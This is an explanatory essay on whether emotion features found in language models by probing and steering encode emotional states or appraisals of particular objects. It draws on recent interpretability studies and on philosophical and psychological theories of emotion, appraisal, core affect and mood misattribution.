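# Should interpretability probe model emotions as states or as appraisals of objects?

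## What is an emotion feature, and what does it mean for an emotion to be about something?

An emotion feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that accompanies a particular emotion concept, such as fear or pride. Researchers look for these patterns by running a model on texts that express different emotions and comparing its internal activity. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search so far, which found patterns for 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extends the work to open-source models.

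Human emotions are usually about something, which the emotion word alone doesn't specify. People are afraid of a dog, or angry at a landlord. If the feature for "afraid" becomes more active during a conversation about medicine, fear is relevant to the conversation, but it could be fear of the dose, the doctor or the cost of treatment. A researcher can learn which from this feature only if it encodes something about the object of the fear, and not just fear in general.

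### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to the guide for non-experts in *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Attention, a mechanism inside each layer, lets the computation for a token use the activations of earlier tokens but not later ones. In "she read the bill and tore it up", attention can bring information about the bill into the activation at "it". After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for each possible next token.

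A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in an activation. Many properties correspond to single directions. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) gives as examples whether a sentence is about France and whether the model is about to refuse a request. If an activation had only two numbers, (2, 1), and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results would give 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. This sum measures how strongly the activation points along the direction. A probe is a simple function that estimates a property from activations, and a linear probe computes little more than this sum. An emotion vector is a direction for one emotion word. Researchers obtain it by a contrastive method, subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on another.

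Steering changes the activation instead of measuring it. The researcher adds a direction while the model is running, and later layers use the altered numbers. Adding three times the direction above to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the reading from 2 to 5. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write about two places with meaningless labels such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They steered the models towards positive or negative states during the passages about one zone, switched the steering off, and asked where the model would like to continue. More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. In five of the seven models, a clear effect remained even when the visible text was identical in every condition and only the stored results of the earlier computation differed.

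Activation patching, another kind of intervention, overwrites some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, to see how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Lincroft and colleagues use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and replace one activation with the corresponding one from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes to "Paris", the replacement activation held enough information to produce it, whereas an unchanged answer means the relevant information was somewhere else.

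### Mara's two letters

Mara opens two letters. One is an electricity bill for a flat she left months ago, and she is furious about it. The other says that a medical scan found nothing wrong, and she is relieved.

Valence is how positive or negative an emotion is, and arousal is how intense or activated it is. Fury is negative and high in arousal; relief is positive and usually calmer. Some psychologists think emotions are built from core affect, a simple feeling that blends the two and need not be about anything. Mara's core affect at breakfast might be mildly pleasant and rather agitated, but nobody could infer the two letters from that.

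An appraisal is an evaluation of something in relation to a person's goals, values and ability to cope. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe it as the process that determines which emotion, if any, a situation produces. Its dimensions include how pleasant an event is, who caused it and whether the person can do anything about it. For Mara, the bill is unpleasant, somebody else's fault and probably fixable with a phone call, while the scan result is pleasant and not caused by anyone. Klinger (2023), in *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?*, cites a 1985 study which found that six such dimensions are enough to describe the differences between fifteen emotions. In one of Klinger's examples, most readers of the sentence "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt" thought the writer was sad, but the writer had felt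 proud. The two interpretations went with different appraisals of how much control the writer had.

Mara is the experiencer of both emotions. The bill and the scan result are their particular objects, the specific things the emotions are about. The philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished these in 1963 from the formal object, which is the evaluative property that an emotion of a given type ascribes to whatever it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives danger as the formal object of fear, loss as that of sadness and a slight as that of anger. Mara's fury, then, casts the bill as a slight or, more loosely, a wrong done to her. For relief, a threat that has gone away seems a fair candidate. (Philosophers dispute whether every emotion has a particular object; moods are the hard case.)

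An emotion's object can also differ from its cause. In Klinger's example, someone is angry at a friend because she ate the emergency chocolate. The friend is the target of the anger, and her eating the chocolate is the cause. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a collection of annotated news headlines, labels the experiencer, the target and the causing event separately. Mara might well be angry at the electricity company because of the bill, but for simplicity we can treat the bill as the object of her anger.

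### Whose emotion, and about what?

The fury is Mara's, and it is about the bill. It is easy to confuse who feels an emotion with what the emotion is about, because in most short texts one person has one emotion about one thing. If Mara had a brother who shrugged at the bill but still worried about the scan, there would be two experiencers with opposite emotions towards the same two objects.

A probe may show whose emotion the model is representing without showing what the emotion is about. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions, each followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. When a calm friend was mentioned again, the reading for calm rose in the model's later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. This is good evidence that the model can retrieve which emotion belongs to which person. It doesn't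 show whether the model represents the objects of those emotions, because the test paired emotions only with people.

Berg and Kaiser found nearly the opposite. When the steered passages described someone else's visit, the hidden effect on the model's choice stayed about the same size. The model's predictions about a third person, who had never been to either zone, shifted just as much. The induced valence seems to have attached to the zone, regardless of who had visited it. Yet the direction they added contained no information about Zone K7. Its connection to the zone came from where in the text they added it, so a direction with no object of its own can still lead the model to treat a particular thing as good or bad.

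### The state view and the appraisal view

On the state view, an emotion feature encodes an emotional state but not its particular object. On the appraisal view, it encodes an evaluation of a particular object. An intermediate possibility is that the feature encodes a formal object, such as danger or loss, but no particular object. It would then represent that something is dangerous, but not what.

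These claims are only about the emotion feature. Any current chatbot can say what Mara is furious about, so that information must be available somewhere in the computation. The disagreement is over whether the emotion feature carries it.

Suppose a researcher measures the features for anger and relief on Mara's story, and then on a second story in which the objects of the two emotions are swapped. In the second story, the clinic has lost her scan, which makes her furious, and the electricity bill is much lower than she feared, which is a relief. The views predict the following.

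| What the feature encodes | Original story | Objects traded |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional condition (state view) | Anger present, relief present | The same |
| Formal object only | A wrong done, a threat gone | The same |
| Evaluation of a particular thing (appraisal view) | Bill: a wrong. Scan: a threat gone | Bill: a threat gone. Scan: a wrong |

Swapping the objects distinguishes the appraisal view from its two rivals, but it doesn't distinguish the rivals from each other. That requires a case where the wrong remains but the emotion is absent. For example, Mara hums over her coffee, with a bill for money she doesn't owe still unopened. A feature for the state of anger should stay low, while a feature for wrongs should rise. In the converse case, Mara wakes up irritable after a bad night, with nobody to blame.

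Sofroniew and colleagues ran a test similar to the unopened bill example. In their prompt, a user feels great, says that all the pain is gone after a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol), and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the reading for "terrified" in the later layers, even on the user's own cheerful words. The reading seems to track danger more than anything the user feels. Defenders of the state view can reply that the fear belongs to the Assistant, the character the model is about to speak as, and the difference was indeed pronounced just before the reply. Defenders of the appraisal view can say that the feature evaluates the dose. The result does not decide between these views because the prompt contains no second object to compare with the dose.

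Distinguishing between similar emotions would not settle whether a feature represents what an emotion is about, either. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, distinguishes anger from indignation by what the person appraises, which is a slight to oneself in anger and a violation of a norm in indignation. Sofroniew and colleagues' word list includes both "angry" and "indignant". A pair of features could separate the two perfectly and still hold no information about the object of either emotion, such as an electricity bill.

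An ordinary linear probe returns one number per token, which doesn't identify the object of the emotion. If the anger reading peaks at the word "bill", the model may be evaluating the bill, or the word may just be in an angry part of the story. So even if the appraisal view were true, the probe's readings might look just like those the state view predicts.

### Representing an emotion and feeling one

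Saying that a model "has" an emotion feature can mean that the model represents an emotion concept, that this representation influences its output, or that the model feels something. These three claims require separate evidence.

A successful probe supports the first claim, but less strongly than it might seem. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) replaced the language model with fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other in a large body of text, and tested them on stories that never name the character's emotion. Averaging the vectors of the words in a story was enough to pick the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for uniform guessing. Stories about grief share a vocabulary even when the word "grief" never occurs. Barenholtz sees better evidence in steering and in prompts like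 the Tylenol one, where a small change in wording changes the meaning.

Steering and patching bear on the second claim. Sofroniew and colleagues found, for example, that steering with emotion vectors changed the model's stated preferences among activities. They use "functional emotions" to mean human-like patterns of expression and behaviour that are mediated by representations of emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross think this label is too generous because a functional emotion must also reorganise processing, as fear does when it narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They think Claude has only learned to represent emotion concepts. Part of this disagreement is about what "functional" means. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) raises the more empirical worry that current tests do not adequately distinguish a state with the causal role of pleasantness or unpleasantness from a preference,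 a value judgement, the attribution of such a state to someone, or role-play.

None of these methods measures feeling. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything". Likewise, "state" in "state view" means an emotional condition that the model represents, which may be Mara's, the user's or the Assistant's. Either view could be true of a system that feels nothing.

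## Must an emotion have an object?

Mara's fury was about a bill, but when she woke up irritable after a bad night, she could not name anything she was irritable about. Philosophers disagree about whether a state like this irritability has no object, and about what would follow if it had none.

In 1874 Franz Brentano revived a medieval idea and proposed that every mental state is directed at something. This directedness is called intentionality, and it has nothing to do with acting on purpose. A state can be about something that doesn't exist. Kind (2013) points out in *The Case Against Representationalism About Moods* that the belief that Vulcan is a planet is about Vulcan, though there is no such planet. Almost everyone who works on emotion now accepts that emotions have objects. In *Emotions Without Objects*, Shargel traces this near consensus partly to Brentano's influence and complains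 that its adherents rarely treat it as needing defence.

### Formal objects and fitting emotions

Kenny's formal object, such as danger for fear, began as a point about logic. An early review of his *Action, Emotion and Will* compares it to the objects of ordinary verbs. Only something inflammable can burn, and a thief can steal only what belongs to somebody else. Similarly, people can be angry only about a restricted range of things. The restriction applies to how a person sees the thing, so Mara could be furious about a correct bill, as long as she saw it as a wrong.

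Ronald de Sousa later divided particular objects into two kinds. A target is an entity, such as the electricity company. A propositional object is a fact or state of affairs, such as that the company charged Mara for a flat she had left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an emotion can have either without the other. I can be angry that my life has turned out a certain way without being angry at anyone, and I can love Mary without any statement capturing what I love about her. Pitcher (1965) describes a man on a swaying bridge who is afraid of falling into the gorge. He fears no thing, person or animal, but his fear still refers to something beyond itself, and only an emotion about nothing at all would be a counterexample to Brentano.

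An emotion is fitting when its particular object has the property that the emotion ascribes to it. Fear of a shark swimming alongside you is fitting because the shark is dangerous. If the shark is a realistic but harmless replica, your fear is unfitting, even if you have good evidence that you are in danger. Fittingness is also separate from morality and self-interest. Amusement at a sexist joke may be fitting if the joke is funny, but it may still be morally wrong, or unwise in front of your boss.

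Emotions can be fitting or unfitting, which is a problem for the view that they are simply feelings. William James held that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes, so we are afraid because we tremble. But nobody can justify a feeling such as the taste of chocolate, whereas Mara can justify her fury by pointing to the date she moved out. Kenny and others concluded that an emotion must be, or at least involve, an evaluation. Later accounts disagree about what kind of evaluation it is and how it relates to the object.

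### Judging, perceiving and feeling towards

Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum hold that emotions are judgements. On the usual reading, Mara's fury is the judgement that the company has wronged her, so a single thought includes both the company and the wrong. This makes fittingness easy to explain, since the fury is fitting if the judgement is true.

Emotions often persist despite judgements that ought to end them, which is a problem for the view that emotions are judgements. Many people sincerely judge that flying is safe and are still terrified on the plane. Nussbaum can reply that they hold two contradictory judgements, because by "judgement" she means accepting how the world seems, which doesn't require language. Bennett Helm objects that this attributes the wrong kind of irrationality to them. A nervous flyer doesn't seem to be irrational in the same way as someone who asserts that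 a plane is both safe and unsafe.

Judgement theorists also appeal to judgement without language to account for animal emotions. John Deigh, in a chapter of Solomon's collection *Thinking about Feeling* (2004), doubts that it is so simple. Horses fleeing a burning stable are terrified, but if the content of their terror is a proposition, it is the sort of thing a complete sentence expresses. Calling the thought wordless doesn't help, because a proposition is already what a sentence means, considered apart from its words. Judgement theorists can loosen the notion of judgement until it covers horses, but then we learn very little about emotions from the claim that they are judgements.

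Christine Tappolet compares emotions to perceptions instead. A visitor on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon can experience it as dangerous while judging that it is safe, just as a pencil in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. In the same way, a nervous flyer can fear flying and judge it safe without contradiction. The comparison also allows for emotions in horses and infants, since they can perceive things for which they have no concepts.

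Helm used the pencil example against this view too. Fearing a platform you judge to be safe is irrational in a way that seeing a straight pencil as bent is not, and the fear also pushes you to get off the platform. Perceptual theorists like Tappolet claim only an analogy with the senses, so they can allow that perceiving danger moves people in a way that seeing a pencil does not. That seems a reasonable reply about motivation, but they still need a further explanation of the irrationality, which the analogy was supposed to make unnecessary.

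Peter Goldie thought that both approaches risked separating the feeling from what it is about. Deonna and Teroni's *Emotions as Attitudes* closely examines his example of a fall on ice. Before the fall, he thought of the ice as dangerous. Afterwards, he felt fear towards it. He now saw the ice itself differently, perhaps in a way that words couldn't capture, rather than having the same thought with a feeling added. Goldie's "feeling towards" is directed at the ice without depending on an accompanying thought for that direction.

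The philosophers Whiting and Goldstein hold that fear of the ice is a composite of an objectless feeling of fear and a thought about ice, which is almost exactly what Goldie denies. Theirs is the closest view in the philosophy of human emotion to the state view of emotion features. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this view as unpersuasive because its support comes from introspection, and most researchers who introspect report that the fear itself is directed at an object. That is a fair reason to doubt the composite view, though a majority of introspective reports is weak evidence for Goldie's.

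Deonna and Teroni accept that fear of the ice feels like one thing, but they deny that this shows it has no distinguishable parts. A good mayonnaise is smooth and still has ingredients. If the ice looked different to Goldie after his fall, that might be because his fear affected his later thoughts about ice. Goldie's defenders would answer that the new way of experiencing the ice is the fear. Introspection seems unlikely to settle which side is right.

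### Evaluation in the body or in the attitude

Jesse Prinz tries to defend James's theory. In his chapter of Solomon's collection, he argues that fear is the perception of a pattern of bodily changes, such as a racing heart and tense muscles. To explain how this perception could be an evaluation, he borrows a general theory that an internal state represents whatever reliably causes it, or whatever it has the function of responding to. A loud noise, a looming object and a sudden loss of support all set off the same bodily pattern because they are dangerous, so perceiving the pattern represents danger. Prinz imagines a mental file of triggers that starts with a few innate entries and grows as a person learns what else is dangerous.

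When someone is afraid of a height, a separate representation of the height causes the bodily perception, which doesn't itself represent the height. The fear fades when that separate representation becomes inactive. Prinz offers this only as a sketch, and a causal link may be too loose to determine what an emotion is about. Suppose remembering an old insult sets Mara's heart racing just as she opens the bill, and she gets angry about the bill, even though the memory started the bodily pattern.

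Prinz later became dissatisfied with his own theory for another reason. In 2018, he and Shargel argued that anything with the function of tracking danger would represent danger equally well, including a judgement with no bodily component, so the body had no special role. On their new account, fear presents a situation as something to escape from and prepares the body to escape, which restores the body's role. But we can still ask whether the thing someone is running from is dangerous, and it is not obvious how an account that drops the representation of danger can explain why that question matters.

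Deonna and Teroni place the evaluation in an emotion's attitude rather than in its content. If one person believes that it will rain tomorrow and another hopes so, the content is the same but the attitudes differ. A belief is correct only if its content is true. That condition comes from the attitude of belief, so the believer doesn't have to think "it is true that it will rain". In the same way, fear of a dog is correct only if the dog is dangerous, and that condition comes from the attitude of fear, so the content can simply be the dog.

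Deonna and Teroni have two good arguments for this. First, Sharon's aloofness can make Jennifer angry and amuse Franz, and it is natural to say that they are reacting differently to the same thing. Second, danger can appear in the content without fear, since one can wonder whether something is dangerous, or be disappointed that it is, without being afraid. They think each attitude is a felt readiness of the whole body. In fear the body is ready to avert the dog's impact, and in anger it is ready to retaliate. The object comes from whatever the emotion is based on, so a person may fear an elephant because she sees one, hears that one is on its way, or imagines one flying.

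Regret is a difficult case for Deonna and Teroni, because it is unclear what the body could be getting ready to do about the past. Different emotions also seem able to share the same readiness. Deonna and Teroni reply by defining readiness broadly, to include contemplating a thing, disengaging from it and suspending all interaction with it. In sadness, they say, the body goes weak. They admit that it is an open empirical question whether enough emotions have distinctive bodily profiles.

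In *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, Rossi and Tappolet (2020) object that the main argument fails to show that formal objects are missing from the content of emotions. Fear could be a distinctive attitude and also represent the dog as dangerous. In *Emotions and their correctness conditions*, Deonna and Teroni answer that emotional attitudes are sensitive to evidence about value, and that this sensitivity is what makes them correct or incorrect. They acknowledge that this raises the question of how a person has access to the value before the emotion begins.

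Part of this dispute may be about words. Mueller (2021) notes that to fear something is to fear it as a danger, and that on one influential account of intentionality, being directed at something under such an aspect is the same as having evaluative content. That still leaves the structural question of whether, when someone fears a dog, the danger belongs to their representation of the dog or to their fear of it.

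### Moods, anxiety and elation

All of these accounts were built for emotions with objects. John Searle argued in 1983 that some forms of nervousness, elation and undirected anxiety have no object. If I have a belief, there must be something I believe, but I can be anxious without being anxious about anything.

Kind suggests that when people say they are grumpy about losing a football match, the loss may be only the cause of their mood, not its object. Feelings other than moods may also lack an object. Kind mentions sudden panic about nothing in particular, and the bittersweet feelings that a Brahms quartet can arouse, which don't seem to be about the music.

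A state that is about nothing in particular can still be about something. Solomon wrote that euphoria and depression are about the whole of our world, which gives each mood one very large object. Kenny said that the objects of a depression are the things that seem black, so its objects are ordinary and change as attention moves from the food to the television to a book. Michael Tye proposed instead that a mood represents a departure from the body's normal equilibrium.

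Mendelovici (2013), in *Intentionalism about moods*, thinks that accounts on which moods represent the world as a whole fit some moods but not all. Representing the whole world takes sophistication, which seems too much to require of every creature that can feel low. Plain sadness also differs from the sadness someone expresses with "Everything's terrible!", and it would be hard to say how if all sadness were about everything.

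Mendelovici's own proposal begins with directed emotions, such as fear of a dog, which presents the dog as scary. She calls scariness and the like "affective properties". An anxious mood has the same quality as anxiety about a performance, and an irritable mood easily turns into irritation with whoever comes into the room. She argues that if this quality is a represented property in the emotion, it is probably one in the mood too, but the mood does not bind it to any object. She compares this to thinking of the concept "cat" without thinking that anything is a cat.

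In *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions* (2013), Mendelovici holds that nothing in the world actually has these affective properties. Fear of a snake then always misrepresents the snake, however venomous it is, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear can be fitting. She has to explain in another way why some fears are more appropriate than others, for example by whether the resulting behaviour is appropriate.

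Kind doubts that anyone can represent a property as unbound. If a fearful mood represents that there is scariness around, it seems to attach the scariness to something unidentified rather than to nothing. She also argues more generally that what a mood represents can't fully explain how it feels. In her example, a new father has been elated for hours, and his elation deepens as he rocks his daughter to sleep. Neither his daughter nor the world has to seem more wonderful to him, and Kind finds it just as implausible that he must represent a deeper shade of unbound rosiness. Conversely, a cheerful person's mood can stay the same on a walk as she passes one thing after another.

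These examples are persuasive against the claim that the feeling of a mood is nothing more than its content, but they don't show that moods have no content. Kind thinks it implausible that moods typically lack content. Her doubt about unbound properties is more damaging to a theory of what moods represent. Cassaghi (2024), in *I Don't Feel like That!*, accepts that moods are undirected and avoids the problem about feeling by denying that they have any distinctive feel, which many people who have been depressed would find hard to believe.

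The line between moods and emotions may be less sharp than the dispute assumes. Ratcliffe (2019) argues in *Emotional Intentionality* that being afraid of something involves both a state with a specific content and a wider disturbance of the world in which the person encounters that thing. If so, even Mara's fury at the bill involves a disturbance that extends well beyond the bill.

### Where would an evaluation be?

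None of these philosophers was describing language models, so any implications for interpretability are inferences from their accounts. If a researcher finds a direction for anger that carries no information about the anger's object, how much of an evaluation has the researcher found?

| Account | Where the evaluation of the bill would be | What the anger direction could be |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | In a complete thought that the bill is a wrong | At most the "is a wrong" part |
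| Perceptual | In the way the bill appears | At most the property, without the thing that has it |
| Feeling towards | In the feeling and the bill together | Something other than the anger itself |
| Embodied appraisal | In a general signal of a wrong, with a link to the bill | The general signal |
| Attitudinal | In the attitude taken towards the bill | The attitude, without its content |
| Unbound property (for moods) | Nowhere, until the property attaches to the bill | The property on its own |

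Only Goldie's account gives reason to think that an object-free anger direction misrepresents anger. We would largely expect such a direction on Deonna and Teroni's account, because the emotion type and the object vary independently. The direction might represent the type while other parts of the activation represent the object, such as the bill. Finding it would therefore not refute the appraisal view if that view allows an evaluation to be spread over several components, but it could count against a version that requires a single direction to carry the whole evaluation.

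Deonna and Teroni say that someone could accept their general framework and define the attitudes by their functions instead of by how they feel. The comparison could then extend to a language model, even though it has no body to make ready. The model's anger towards a bill would be whatever plays the role of anger when the model processes the bill.

The same direction would fit Whiting and Goldstein's view that anger has no object and merely occurs alongside a thought that does. On this view, Mara's original story and the version with the objects swapped would have the same components: anger, relief, the bill and the scan. The stories must therefore differ in which emotion goes with which object.

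## Can human feeling come apart from what it is about?

If Mara's fury were an objectless feeling that merely accompanied a thought about a bill, she could have the same feeling without that thought, or with a thought about something else. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea. In some of their theories, an emotion starts as a simple feeling and acquires an object later, while in others it starts as an evaluation of something and so has an object from the beginning.

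### Core affect

Russell (2003) set out the best-known theory of the first kind in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*. He compares core affect, the blend of valence and arousal, to felt body temperature. It is always present, a person can notice it at any moment, and a person can feel hot without knowing why. Hormones, drugs, the time of day and a week of stress at work all change core affect. People have no direct access to these causes, so they have to infer why they feel as they do.

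Core affect becomes directed at something through this inference, which Russell calls attribution. It requires a change in core affect, an object, and a link between the two in the person's mind. In his example, Alice is walking through the woods when a bear steps into her path. Her core affect changes from tranquillity to distress, and she takes the bear to be the cause. Attribution is usually quick and automatic, but it can go wrong. Russell cites an experiment in which stimuli too brief to notice produced the same feeling, which appeared as a mood in some circumstances and as a liking for a drink in others.

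Evaluation can also occur without feeling. Russell distinguishes core affect, which is how Alice feels, from affective quality, which is the bear's capacity to change how she feels. A depressed patient may admit that a sunset is beautiful and feel no better for it. The patient has then evaluated the sunset without any change in core affect.

This theory gives only limited support to the state view of emotion features. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly aroused, and Russell concedes that his earlier model, which had only these two dimensions, could not explain how they differ. In the newer theory, the difference comes from other ingredients, including what Alice thinks the bear will do and her running away from it. She recognises the combination as fear, much as people recognise a constellation among stars. The only ingredient that doesn't involve the bear is her unpleasant, highly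 aroused feeling. So the theory gives reason to expect an objectless representation of valence or arousal, but not of fear.

### Appraisal theories

In *Progress on a cognitive-motivational-relational theory of emotion* (1991), Richard Lazarus combined appraisals into "core relational themes", one for each emotion. The theme of anger is a demeaning offence against me or mine, and the theme of sadness is an irrevocable loss. These themes closely resemble the philosophers' formal objects.

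In the 1985 study behind the six dimensions mentioned earlier, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to remember times when they had felt each of fifteen emotions and to rate how they had appraised the situation. The dimensions were how pleasant the situation was, how much effort it seemed to need, how much attention they gave it, how certain they were about it, whether they or somebody else was responsible (human agency), and whether people or impersonal circumstances were in control (situational control). Ellsworth and Smith (1988) report in *From Appraisal to Emotion* that pleasantness explained more of the variation among the fifteen emotions than any other dimension, but did little to distinguish the unpleasant emotions from each other. Human agency distinguished those best.

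Klaus Scherer added that people make these checks in order. They check whether something is new, then whether it is pleasant in itself, whether it matters to their goals, whether they can cope with it, and finally whether it fits their own standards and those of other people. Each result changes the body and the readiness to act, so the emotion develops along the way. Mara might hear the letterbox, notice the ugly red print, see the amount, remember that she can phone the company, and only then realise that she doesn't owe the money. Despite the different starting points, the lists of questions overlap a good deal. A table in the handbook chapter *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* pairs Scherer's novelty check with Smith and Ellsworth's attention, and his check on who caused the event with their human agency.

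In 1988, Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins classified emotions by the kind of thing they respond to. People are pleased or displeased about events, approve or disapprove of what agents do, and like or dislike objects. Anger at the electricity company combines disapproval of what it did with displeasure at the result. The three researchers use "object" narrowly, for things like a painting or a meal, whereas a philosopher would also count the event and the company as objects. Of all the appraisal theories, theirs makes the object in this broader sense most central. Even so, the type of emotion determines only what kind of object it has. Disapproval, for example, must be directed at something an agent did, but that could be any agent.

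### One loss, three emotions

Suppose Mara's grandfather's watch is broken beyond repair because a jeweller dropped it, because she put it through the wash, or because a river flooded her flat. On Smith and Ellsworth's dimensions, the three cases have much in common. The loss is just as unpleasant, she is just as certain that the watch won't run again, and she may find it equally hard to think about anything else. But she holds a different person or thing responsible in each case. The theory predicts that she will be angry with the jeweller, guilty about the wash, and sad about the flood. Roseman, Spindel and Jose's chart shows the same pattern, linking anger to events caused by other people, guilt to events caused by oneself, and sorrow to events caused by circumstances.

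Ellsworth and Smith tested this prediction with 240 Stanford students. Each student described an unpleasant experience that fitted one of ten descriptions, such as "when you felt that someone else was responsible for what was happening". None of the descriptions named an emotion. The students then rated how strongly they had felt various emotions, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). These are the average ratings for the five descriptions that bear on the watch:

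| Who or what was responsible or in control | Anger | Guilt | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Someone else | 5.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Circumstances beyond anyone's control | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

The results for anger and guilt fit the prediction well, although most students reported blends of emotions and anger was never low. The result for sadness is weaker. Experiences that nobody controlled also tended to be more unpleasant and more important, and after Ellsworth and Smith adjusted for such differences, the gap in sadness was no longer reliable. Perhaps deaths and illnesses are sad because of how bad they are, rather than because nobody is to blame. Selecting experiences by certainty or attention produced none of the predicted differences.

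Much of the evidence for appraisal theories has this form. In *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal*, for instance, Scherer (1997) asked 2,921 people in 37 countries to recall experiences of seven emotions and answer questions about how they had appraised the events. People who remember being angry may remember blaming someone partly because they know that anger usually involves blame. Recall also cannot show whether Scherer's checks happen in the order he proposes. Smith and Lazarus avoided some of these problems by having people imagine unfolding scenarios designed to evoke particular appraisals. They found good support for anger, guilt and fear, and again weaker support for sadness, which they attributed partly to scenarios that failed to evoke the right appraisals.

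The dimensions that appraisal theorists measure can be as free of a particular object as core affect is, even though the theorists hold that people appraise particular things. The students rated "this situation" as a whole. The agency scale runs from oneself to someone else, and "someone else" could be the jeweller, Mara's brother or the electricity company. A complete set of ratings could therefore indicate that something unpleasant, unfair and certain had happened and that someone else was at fault, without identifying what happened or who that was.

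### A mood that people mistake for a verdict

The most famous evidence that a feeling can attach to the wrong thing comes from two experiments in Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's paper *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983).

In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed, told others that it had made them elated, and told the rest nothing. The students then described a happy or sad event from their past in detail and rated how satisfied they were with their lives. Those who had described a sad event were less satisfied, unless they could blame the room for how they felt. Among those who had described a happy event, what they had heard about the room made no difference.

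This design was meant to separate the effect of the feeling from that of the memories that produced it. A student who has just written about a bereavement has sad thoughts in mind, and these alone could make life look worse. But the thoughts were equally available to students who blamed the room for their mood, and those students' ratings did not fall. In *Mood as Information*, a retrospective on the experiments, Schwarz and Clore (2003) write that people seem to ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" and can misread a feeling they already had as the answer.

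In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people, either on the first two sunny days of spring after a long grey spell or several days into a new period of rain. They pretended to be calling from out of town. They asked some people about life satisfaction straight away, first asked others in passing how the weather was, and first told a third group that the study was about weather and mood. People who heard nothing about the weather were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days. When the interviewer had mentioned the weather, the difference disappeared because rain no longer lowered the ratings.

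Later researchers have mostly failed to find the difference this experiment depends on. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the original effect at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married and people who were widowed in the past year. He describes two much larger studies. One linked weather records to about 90,000 answers in an Australian household survey and found an effect of "basically zero". The other, with a million Americans, found no effect either, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. But the Australian researchers, Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), report "robust evidence" in *Subjective wellbeing* that daily weather affects life satisfaction. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a sample of that size can reliably detect an effect too small to matter.

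Neither survey drew people's attention to the weather, which was the important part of the experiment. Schwarz objected to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about misattributing moods, and that the surveys didn't measure mood. That is true, but the weather has to change people's moods before they can misattribute them, and Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, notes that studies have largely failed to detect such a change. Simonsohn himself concludes that the theory may still be right. The soundproofed room experiment is better evidence for it than the weather experiment, because describing a sad event makes people sad more reliably than bad weather does. But it is a single experiment, with about ten people for each combination of mood and instructions.

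Other experiments suggest that a feeling's effect on a judgement depends on what is being judged. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review, describes one in which people sat in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. The pleasant room raised their ratings of life in general but lowered their ratings of their own housing, presumably because they used the room as a standard for judging similar places.

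### Did the feeling come before its object?

Misattribution fits Russell's theory. A remark about the room changed what people took their feeling to be about, which should not happen if a feeling arrives with its object already fixed. The feeling and its object therefore seem to be separate things that the mind has to put together. Schwarz and Clore don't think this requires a conscious decision. By default, people treat a feeling as relevant to whatever they have in mind at the time. Similarly, in Berg and Kaiser's experiment, the valence they added to a language model attached to whichever zone the model was writing about.

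The students' sadness began with the event they were describing, so it had an object at first. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a feeling can outlast its object and transfer to another than that feelings start without one. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger works in the same way. While Mara is angry about the bill, she is unlikely to mistake that anger for a reaction to her brother. An hour later, when it has faded into irritability, she is more likely to make that mistake.

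Appraisal theorists' simplest reply is that the experiments are about moods. Schwarz and Clore largely agree, since they think specific emotions depend on appraisals that identify their own source.

In *Appraisal Theory* (2013), Ellsworth argues that a person can feel emotional after making only one or two appraisals. Someone who hears a faint noise they can't identify, for example, has noticed little except that something is new, and their feeling may change from interest to apprehension to annoyance. On this account, a feeling without an object may be an unfinished appraisal.

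People can also appraise something without realising it. Robert Zajonc argued in 1980 that feelings come before the thinking that supposedly produces them, and Lazarus spent years disputing this. Kappas (2006), in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, thinks the debate left many readers with the mistaken idea that appraisal is slow and deliberate. If appraisals can be fast and unwitting, people who can't say what their feeling is about may still have appraised something.

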